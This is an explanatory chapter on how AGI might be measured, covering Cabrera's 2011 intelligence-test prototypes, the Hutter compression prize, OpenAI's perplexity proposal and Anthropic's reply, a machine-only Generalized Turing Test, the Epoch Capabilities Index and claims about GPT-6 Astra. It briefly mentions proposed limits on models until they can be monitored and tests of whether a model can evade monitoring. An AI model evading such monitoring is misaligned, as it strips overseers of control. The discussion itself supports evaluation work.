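Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, did include people when testing prototypes from a project led by Hernández-Orallo. One aim was to check whether the difference in scores between people and a simple algorithm matched the real difference in intelligence.

The algorithm was Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimate of each action's value in each situation and adjusts it after every reward. Each environment was a small set of connected cells. A good character and an evil one moved in the same pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards behind. The player had to find the positive rewards and avoid the negative ones. Twenty people and the algorithm each played seven environments, ranging from three cells to nine.

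The average scores of the people and the Q-learning algorithm did not differ significantly. Twenty people are too few to prove that the two were equal, but a test of general intelligence should have shown an enormous gap, because Q-learning couldn't read, hold a conversation or use what it had learned in one environment to help with the next.

The test probably missed these differences because random simple environments leave out most of what makes people intelligent. They contain no language and no objects that behave like real ones, so people can't use what they already know. The exercises didn't build on one another, so the algorithm lost nothing by starting from scratch each time. People also had to make sense of an unfamiliar display, whereas the algorithm received the same information as ready-made symbols. Insa Cabrera suggested adapting the complexity better to the player, adding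 social behaviour and making the results more reliable. The lack of social behaviour is particularly revealing, because a test that weights all simple worlds equally will rarely produce one with other intelligent agents, yet people spend their lives among them.

### Compressing text

A test based on human writing avoids this problem, because the writing reflects what people know and do. In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for AI. A program that predicts text better can store it in less space. If the program gave the letter that comes next a probability of 1/2, an ideal code needs one bit to record it. If the probability was only 1/16, the code needs four bits.

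Predicting text well takes more than knowing how words are spelled. To predict the last word of a detective story's final chapter, a program would have to work out who the murderer was. Mahoney linked prediction to Turing's game. He argued that a program with the probability of every possible conversation could calculate how likely each answer was to follow a question, then reply as a person would.

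Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a contest in 2006. Since 2020, entrants have had to compress a billion characters of Wikipedia, and the prize fund is €500,000. The size of the program that restores the text counts toward the total compressed size. Otherwise, an entrant could contaminate the test by storing the whole text in the program and "compressing" it to almost nothing.

By September 2024 the record was about 111 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per character. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated from how well people guessed the next letter that ordinary English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The record is in the middle of that range, but the winning program can't answer questions about the text it compressed. The comparison with Shannon's estimate is also rough, because Wikipedia's files include a lot of repetitive formatting.

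The contest's rules also exclude the most capable systems. A language model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 billion bytes, 14 times the size of the file. Goertzel's worry that entrants would win by making small adjustments to existing compressors has proved fairly accurate.

Compression seems to capture something general when the model's own size isn't counted as part of the compressed data. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It reduced small pieces of images to 43% of their original size and recorded speech to 16%, beating the standard formats PNG and FLAC.

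### OpenAI's perplexity scores

The most prominent proposal to use prediction as the standard came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) described modern AI as drawing on a single basic process, training a compressor or predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

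To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

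OpenAI measured its models on its own source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the approximate values and the abilities Pachocki associated with them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What arrived with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
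| A newer model | 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |

If the logarithms are natural, the fall in log-perplexity from 0.99 to 0.76 means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

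Pachocki proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not specify where the first limit should be. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called a week later for limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each increase.

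Benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, but a developer can measure perplexity on the same text for years. Perplexity also requires no judges or human volunteers, and it still works when machines surpass people.

Loss per token is less useful for comparing models from different companies, because each company measures its models on its own data and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 270. If it divides the passage into 300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.9. If another model has the same total loss but divides the passage into 250 longer tokens, its loss per token is 1.08, although its prediction is equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for the difference in tokens, and companies could agree on a common text to test on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure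 of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how text is divided into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Improvements in log-perplexity are also hard to interpret because nobody knows how low it can go. It can't fall to zero, since some text is unpredictable even for a perfect predictor. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code has closed more than half of the remaining gap if the lowest possible value is 0.65, but only about an eighth if it is 0.30.

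A value on the scale also doesn't show what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Pachocki expects important new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones, according to KIberblick.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. The model then learns through reinforcement learning to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant, which can greatly increase what it can do without making it better at predicting text.

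The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores below. They are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

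The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores below o1 and o3. A limit at 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

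Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it matters that other data agree. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose over time at about half the rate of the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, even a strictly enforced limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

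Perplexity can be misleading even without a second stage of training, because it rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models answer ten questions. The first gets nine right, giving each of those answers a probability of 0.6, and gives the correct answer to the tenth a probability of 0.3. The second gets only eight right, but gives each of those answers a probability of 0.99 and the correct answers to the other two a probability of 0.4 each. The first model is more accurate, but the second has the better (lower) average loss, 0.19 compared with 0.58. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves the general point. A more confident new model gets a better perplexity score only if its accuracy has risen enough to justify the confidence, but the accuracy it needs can still be lower than that of a more cautious rival.

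Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score depends on benchmarks, so someone still has to choose the tasks, which using perplexity was supposed to avoid.

### Where could a pass mark come from?

Neither scale has a point at which AGI begins. Universal intelligence has a maximum, AIXI's score, but no fraction of it is known to correspond to being able to do what people can. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They suspected that our brains are so specialised for human senses that we might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The 2011 experiment supports that suspicion, because Q-learning would have been a borderline candidate for AGI if the pass mark had been the average human score.

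The human score is an even worse pass mark for prediction. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than a language model with only 125 million parameters, which could barely sustain a coherent paragraph. People understand text far better than that model, but they have no practice at assigning probabilities to fragments of words.

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains how to give perplexity a more meaningful threshold. The method uses a hypothetical ideal judge who knows the exact statistics of human writing and reads a model's text one token at a time. On average, each token adds evidence that the writer is a machine, roughly equal to the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. A judge who wants odds of 99 to 1 needs evidence of ln 99, or about 4.6. That takes about 92 tokens if the gap is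 0.05 and about 920 if it is 0.005. A model with lower perplexity therefore takes longer to detect in a Turing test.

A tester could then require a model to go undetected for, for example, the length of a scientific paper. But real judges need more text than an ideal judge, and only an experiment with people can show how much more. Another problem is that the threshold measures imitation. Liu calculated that a model able to write humanlike science papers by this standard would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. By November 2026 OpenAI had a model that solved open mathematics problems at a tiny fraction of that cost, without needing to reproduce the statistics of human writing.

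The remaining option is to give people and models the same work and find the perplexity at which models begin to match people. That threshold would hold only until somebody improved the later stages of training. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same perplexity, so GPT-4o would pass any threshold that o3 passes. Finding the threshold also requires comparing models with people directly, and that comparison is better evidence of AGI than the perplexity score.

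## Scoring machines against one another

Testers can also do without people by comparing machines with each other, much as chess ratings compare players without defining perfect play. In one method, models play Turing's game against each other. Another combines their results on many benchmarks into a single scale.

### A Turing test for machines only

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without human participants. In this Generalized Turing Test, a machine, B, questions one hidden witness. Half the time the witness is another copy of B, and half the time it is a different machine, A, instructed to imitate B. B can ask anything, then has to say whether the witness is the same model as itself. A passes if B does no better than chance plus a small margin, ε, which the tester chooses.

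B's distinguishing advantage, d, is the amount by which its success rate exceeds 1/2:

d = (share of its own copies B recognises + share of imitators B catches) / 2 − 1/2.

An interrogator's advantage is 0.5 if it is always right and zero if it guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised its own copies in 39 of 40 games (97.5%) and caught Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 of 40 (55%). Its advantage was about 0.26, so Gemini failed under any reasonable choice of margin. Opus never caught OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 40 games, so its advantage was slightly below zero and GPT-5.4 passed.

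The definition works badly when the interrogator can't recognise its own copies. GPT-5.4 correctly answered "different" in 39 of 40 games against Opus, but it recognised its own copies in only 7 of 39 because it gave the same answer almost every time. Its advantage was therefore only 0.08, so Opus passes at a margin of 0.1. A tester should count a pass only against an interrogator that reliably accepts its own copies and rejects a weak imitator.

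### Nine models and 2,160 games

Mitropolsky and colleagues tried the test on nine language models available in late April 2026. They ran 40 games for each combination of the three strongest models and 25 for every other combination.

Each model receives three scores. The fooling score is the average rate at which the other models accept it as one of their own. The distinguishing score is its average success rate as interrogator, where giving the same answer every time would earn 0.5. The Turing score is the average of the two. GPT-5.4 was very good at fooling the other models (0.907) but hardly better than chance as an interrogator (0.550), which gives it a Turing score of about 0.729.

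The last column of the table shows how the nine models rank against one another on a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

| Model | Fooling | Distinguishing | Turing score | Leaderboard rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 | 4 |
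| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 9 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring pairs, even though nobody wrote any questions for the game. But the nine models range from the best then available to one small enough to run on a laptop, and almost any broad measure would put them in roughly the right order. The leaders are harder to rank. Gemini's lead over Opus is only 0.022, which could be chance, and their order also depends on giving the two roles equal weight. If fooling counted twice as much as distinguishing, GPT-5.4 would beat Gemini by 0.788 to 0.755.

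More questions helped the strong interrogators. When Mitropolsky and colleagues fixed the number of turns, Opus's success at spotting Gemini rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. Ministral, the weakest model, almost never spotted Gemini however many turns it had. These fixed-turn experiments were small, and Opus spotted Gemini only 55% of the time in the main experiment, where it could stop at any point. The 90% may be partly luck, or Opus may have stopped too soon in the main experiment.

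### Why passes don't add up

Even if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A may not be able to imitate C, because passing against B only requires A to handle B's questions. Suppose B asks every witness about cooking and C asks every witness to play chess. A cooks as well as B but can't play chess, while B can do both, so A passes against B and B passes against C, but A fails against C.

Mitropolsky and colleagues proved that passes do carry over if B sometimes plays a game within the game. With probability ζ, B tells its witness to imitate C, then asks exactly what C would ask. A can't consistently pass against such an interrogator without coping with C's questions too. Under some further assumptions, A then passes against C with a margin of

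ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ.

Here α is the margin for A against B, β is the margin for B against C, and γ is how far B's questioning differs from C's. The term δ is the chance that A does worse when told to imitate C directly than when told to imitate B imitating C. If α is 0.01, β, γ and δ are each 0.02, and B plays the inner game 20% of the time (ζ = 0.2), then ε is 0.11. But if B plays the inner game only 1% of the time, α/ζ alone is 1. No interrogator can have an advantage above 0.5, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that today's models meet the conditions.

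The conditions are simpler if a single interrogator judges every game and asks nearly the same questions whichever model it is looking for. If it asks the same questions 99% of the time, two passes with margins of 0.05 guarantee a third with a margin of about 0.11. But the ranking then depends on the interrogator. Opus came first when DeepSeek judged four other models and last when Qwen did.

In the main experiment, with the margin set to zero, passes carried over from B to C in just under 60% of cases. Some of the failures are probably noise, since two evenly matched models will land on either side of a zero margin by chance. Averaging each model's results gives a ranking even when the individual results form cycles, as chess ratings do. But the averages depend on which other models are in the pool, so adding several easily fooled models would raise every model's fooling score.

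A shared password defeats the basic test. Suppose every copy of B stores the same secret word and B begins each game by asking for it. B's copies answer correctly and every imitator fails, however capable, so even a very simple program could be impossible to imitate. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore added a version in which A can question a copy of B before the game. If that copy gives the password when asked, A can repeat it and pass perfectly.

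Letting models prepare had mixed effects. Gemini's imitation of Opus became almost impossible to detect, but its imitation of Mistral Large got worse. Some models seem to have picked up a few quirks from the copy they questioned and exaggerated them.

### Style or ability?

Mitropolsky and colleagues classified the questions in 2,817 games, including some from the version with preparation. The interrogator asked about style or identity in 88.5% of these games, and in 62.6% it asked substantive questions, such as ones on mathematics, science, coding or facts. Only 7.2% had substantive questions and none about style or identity. The questioning was still more demanding than the small talk in the human-judged games.

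As in Turing's game, a model can lose for reasons unrelated to ability. In one game, Gemini suspected that the witness was an Anthropic model and asked it for a haiku about its true identity. The witness, Opus, revealed itself in a poem that ended "Claude beneath the veil".

To separate style from ability, Mitropolsky and colleagues told the interrogators to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one substantive question. In another version, they also told the interrogators to ask the hardest questions whose answers they could check. The table shows how often each interrogator caught the imitator.

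| Interrogator | Imitator | Normal rules | No style cues | No style cues, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3 32B | 96% | 28% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ministral 8B | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 36% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 32B | 100% | 88% | 60% |

Nearly all of Opus's success against Gemini came from style, which is understandable because the two have similar abilities. The Qwen result is stronger evidence against the claim that the test measures capability, because Qwen is a much weaker model and Opus still missed it in 72% of games when judging by substance. Hard questions helped Opus catch Qwen but made Gemini worse at it, for reasons that aren't clear. Only Ministral was weak enough for Opus to catch it almost every time under every set of rules.

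Mitropolsky and colleagues accept that agreement with leaderboards doesn't show that the test measures general intelligence. More capable models may be better at mimicry along with everything else, just as people with high IQs tend to have large vocabularies. If so, the Turing score would be a rough guide to capability only until developers began training models to win the game.

### One scale from many benchmarks

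Capability indices compare machines by their results on ordinary tasks, so mimicry doesn't matter. But benchmarks soon become too easy, so the designers of these indices must still compare many pairs of models that have never been tested on the same one.

The best-known index, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, deals with this through item response theory. Educational testers developed the theory to compare students who had sat different exams. It resembles a chess rating in which the questions are the opponents: a student gains more by beating a hard question than an easy one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI, treating each benchmark as a single question with a score between 0 and 1. The formula is

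expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that shows how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. Suppose model X has taken only an old benchmark and scored 73%, while model Y has taken only a new one and also scored 73%. Model Z took both, scoring 73% on the old one and 27% on the new. If both slopes are 1, a score of 73% puts a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27% puts it one unit below. Z's scores therefore show that the new benchmark is two units harder than the old one, so Y must be two units more capable than X, although X and Y took no benchmark in common.

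The slope matters because benchmarks of equal difficulty can separate models to different degrees. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

### What the index can show

The index ranks models fairly well. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version of the theory to a separate collection of results and compared the resulting ranking of 74 models with the index's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

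A single number also captures much of what benchmarks have in common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Among current models, then, success on one benchmark predicts success on others, which partly answers Goertzel's objection that programs that solved verbal analogies could do nothing else useful.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general factor explained about half the variation in scores. A weaker factor, "Claudiness", combined strength at multi-step computer tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics, a pattern typical of Anthropic's models at the time. The general factor doesn't necessarily reflect a single underlying ability, and the article describes two possible explanations for it. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on very different tasks, and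 improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for AGI. If the world is deep, a high index is evidence that a model will also do well on tasks nobody prepared it for. If it is contingent, the index mainly shows how many kinds of task the model's developer has worked on. The article suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and seeing whether it follows the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

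A single number also hides differences between skills. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first topped the index with 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 164. But on an index made only from software engineering benchmarks, Fable led 167 to 164, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, Astra's overall score had risen to 169 and Fable's to 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it.

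The index also has the problem of weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

### How big is a point?

Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 150. It could as easily have chosen 0 and 1. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80.

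Epoch AI treats equal gaps between scores as equal, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that this equality comes from the formula rather than from the models. The formula assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and slope. On that curve, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as raising it from 73% to 88%. Other curves can fit the data about as well and would space the models differently, but they would hardly change the order. Lewis's objection therefore applies to claims about the size of an improvement and much less to the ranking.

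Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Developers introduced reasoning models that year, which would explain a real acceleration. But researchers also introduced many new benchmarks then, mostly for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and Lewis calculates that the new benchmarks distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. So the apparent acceleration may partly reflect a change in the tests.

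The points are easier to interpret when they are related to how long tasks take people. The research group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted time horizons well, and when the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. But this means measuring machines against people again, and because METR's tasks are mostly about software, the conversion may not hold for other work.

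### Why a ranking has no pass mark

Neither method can show when a machine has become general. Two copies of ELIZA would be indistinguishable to each other, so each would pass the Generalized Turing Test. A pool of only 1960s chatbots would still have a winner. The index has no maximum, and the only difference its formula defines between scores of 130 and 170 is that 170 is higher.

To set a pass mark, testers have to place on the scale something whose generality they have established in another way. People are the obvious choice. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* describes an attempt to add several levels of human ability to the index. Under the index's formula, a more capable participant must do better on every benchmark, but some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Claude Fable 5 did far worse than people on the visual exam described earlier,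 yet it would beat most people at advanced mathematics, so no single capability score for people fits both results. The project therefore tried four skill scales instead of one, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves testers to decide how high a machine must score on each.

A machine could be the reference instead. If researchers agreed that some system was general, another that matched it on a broad range of hard tasks would have a good claim to be general too. But they would first have to test the reference system itself, because ranking above other systems doesn't show that it is general. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its index. Most people would fail those tasks too, so the result doesn't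 rule out general intelligence, but it shows that the top score on a relative scale doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job.

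## Judging a claim that a system has passed: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and presented it as the start of an "AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hedged at the press briefing, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In an interview recorded before the launch, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", and said that, for him personally, "I do think we're there" (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

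On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips. The same day, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but according to Fortune (2026) his September post didn't mention that definition. No AI is known to have built such a company. Huang profits when people buy chips for AI, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make his claim false.

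Brockman told Stratechery how much he admired Turing for replacing an undefined word with a test. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (10 September 2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which has its own research conference and journal, therefore compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed.

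### Direct evidence and borrowed evidence

The table shows some of what the society found.

| Test | What it covers | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional workflows | 59.3% |
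| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard questions in many disciplines | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating tasks | 41.4% |
| Turing's imitation game | Conversing like a human | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something its designers can't account for | Only from earlier GPT models |

The society added that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The week between the launch and the report was too short to finish some of the older tests. The school test takes months of lessons, and the coffee test needs a robot.

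Results from earlier models are weak evidence of how Astra would do in Turing's game. Astra is more capable, but a more capable model isn't necessarily better at the game, so only testing Astra can show whether it wins more games than its predecessors or fewer.

### Learning a game without instructions

The most important direct result came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that grew out of François Chollet's work. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game, and one plays well after five hands while the other needs 500. A test of their final skill would score them equally, but by Chollet's definition the first showed far more intelligence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses a learning-based definition of AGI that rests on the same idea.

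The benchmark consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The games assume only very basic knowledge, so someone who has read widely should have little advantage.

To compare machines with people, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. If five players finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 70 and 90 actions, the baseline is 40. A machine that needs 80 has used twice as much experience as the typical finisher. The baseline excludes players who gave up, so it is somewhat harder to beat than a typical person's performance.

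Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledged that it was wrong.

An action count includes only the experience a player gains inside the game. It leaves out everything Astra learned in training, which might include thousands of other games, and all the reasoning it does between moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. People cost ARC Prize about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts. Astra used moves more efficiently than people did, but it might not count as more efficient under a definition that includes all prior experience.

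### 62.7% or 99.9%?

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much the model reasons.

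| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous scores come from different settings, but this hardly matters because Astra scores above 96% at every setting with the adapter. Memory made much more difference than extra reasoning. The action-efficiency figures also come from runs with the adapter, so they don't show how Astra compares with people when it has only its notes.

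The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. The harness explains the gap but not how Astra solved the games, because the adapter preserves what the model has worked out and contains no information about the rules. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much worse with similar help. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described an experiment with that model on the public games. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, far below Astra's 99.9%.

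The right score depends on what someone is claiming. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. This view has some merit, since deciding what to write down is a useful skill. But nobody tests people by wiping their memory after each move and handing them their notes, and most people would probably do badly on such a test. Claims of AGI are also usually about a whole system, which is what customers use. It seems fair to count the higher score as long as the extra software is general-purpose and the developer doesn't change it between tests. OpenAI uses the same two features in its ordinary products, so the adapter meets the first condition.

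In a more elaborate setup, a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so this is not a fair comparison with people. ARC Prize treats it as a result for the model and its tools together, under different conditions.

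The human figure needs as much scrutiny as Astra's. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%. If that estimate is roughly right for the hidden games too, Astra beat the average tester even with the standard harness.

### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

On launch day Brockman announced that ARC-AGI-3 was "saturated", meaning that scores had reached the top and could no longer distinguish better models. ARC Prize agreed that Astra was a major advance but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that saturation would not prove that a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and goals, whereas much of what people do has no clear rules or agreed goal. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information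 Age that the benchmark measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out many other aspects of AGI.

Another reason for caution is that a model can nearly master one test of learning and still do poorly on the next, so Astra could do badly on a test that nobody has designed yet. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, which used still puzzles, but it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official conditions. Only part of that drop was due to the harness.

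Improvement was also fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives those two models 0.43% and 0.18%. After Astra, two entries from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic had scored above 96% by 17 November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. If Astra's score proved AGI, then three companies had it within eleven weeks. The newer test still separates some models well, since Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

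### Ten tasks, eight needed

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had published in December 2024, long before Astra. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out their bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of that year. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

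| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
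| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000. A panel of judges will decide who wins. The rules don't allow ten completely separate systems for the tasks, but they do allow some tailoring at a reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

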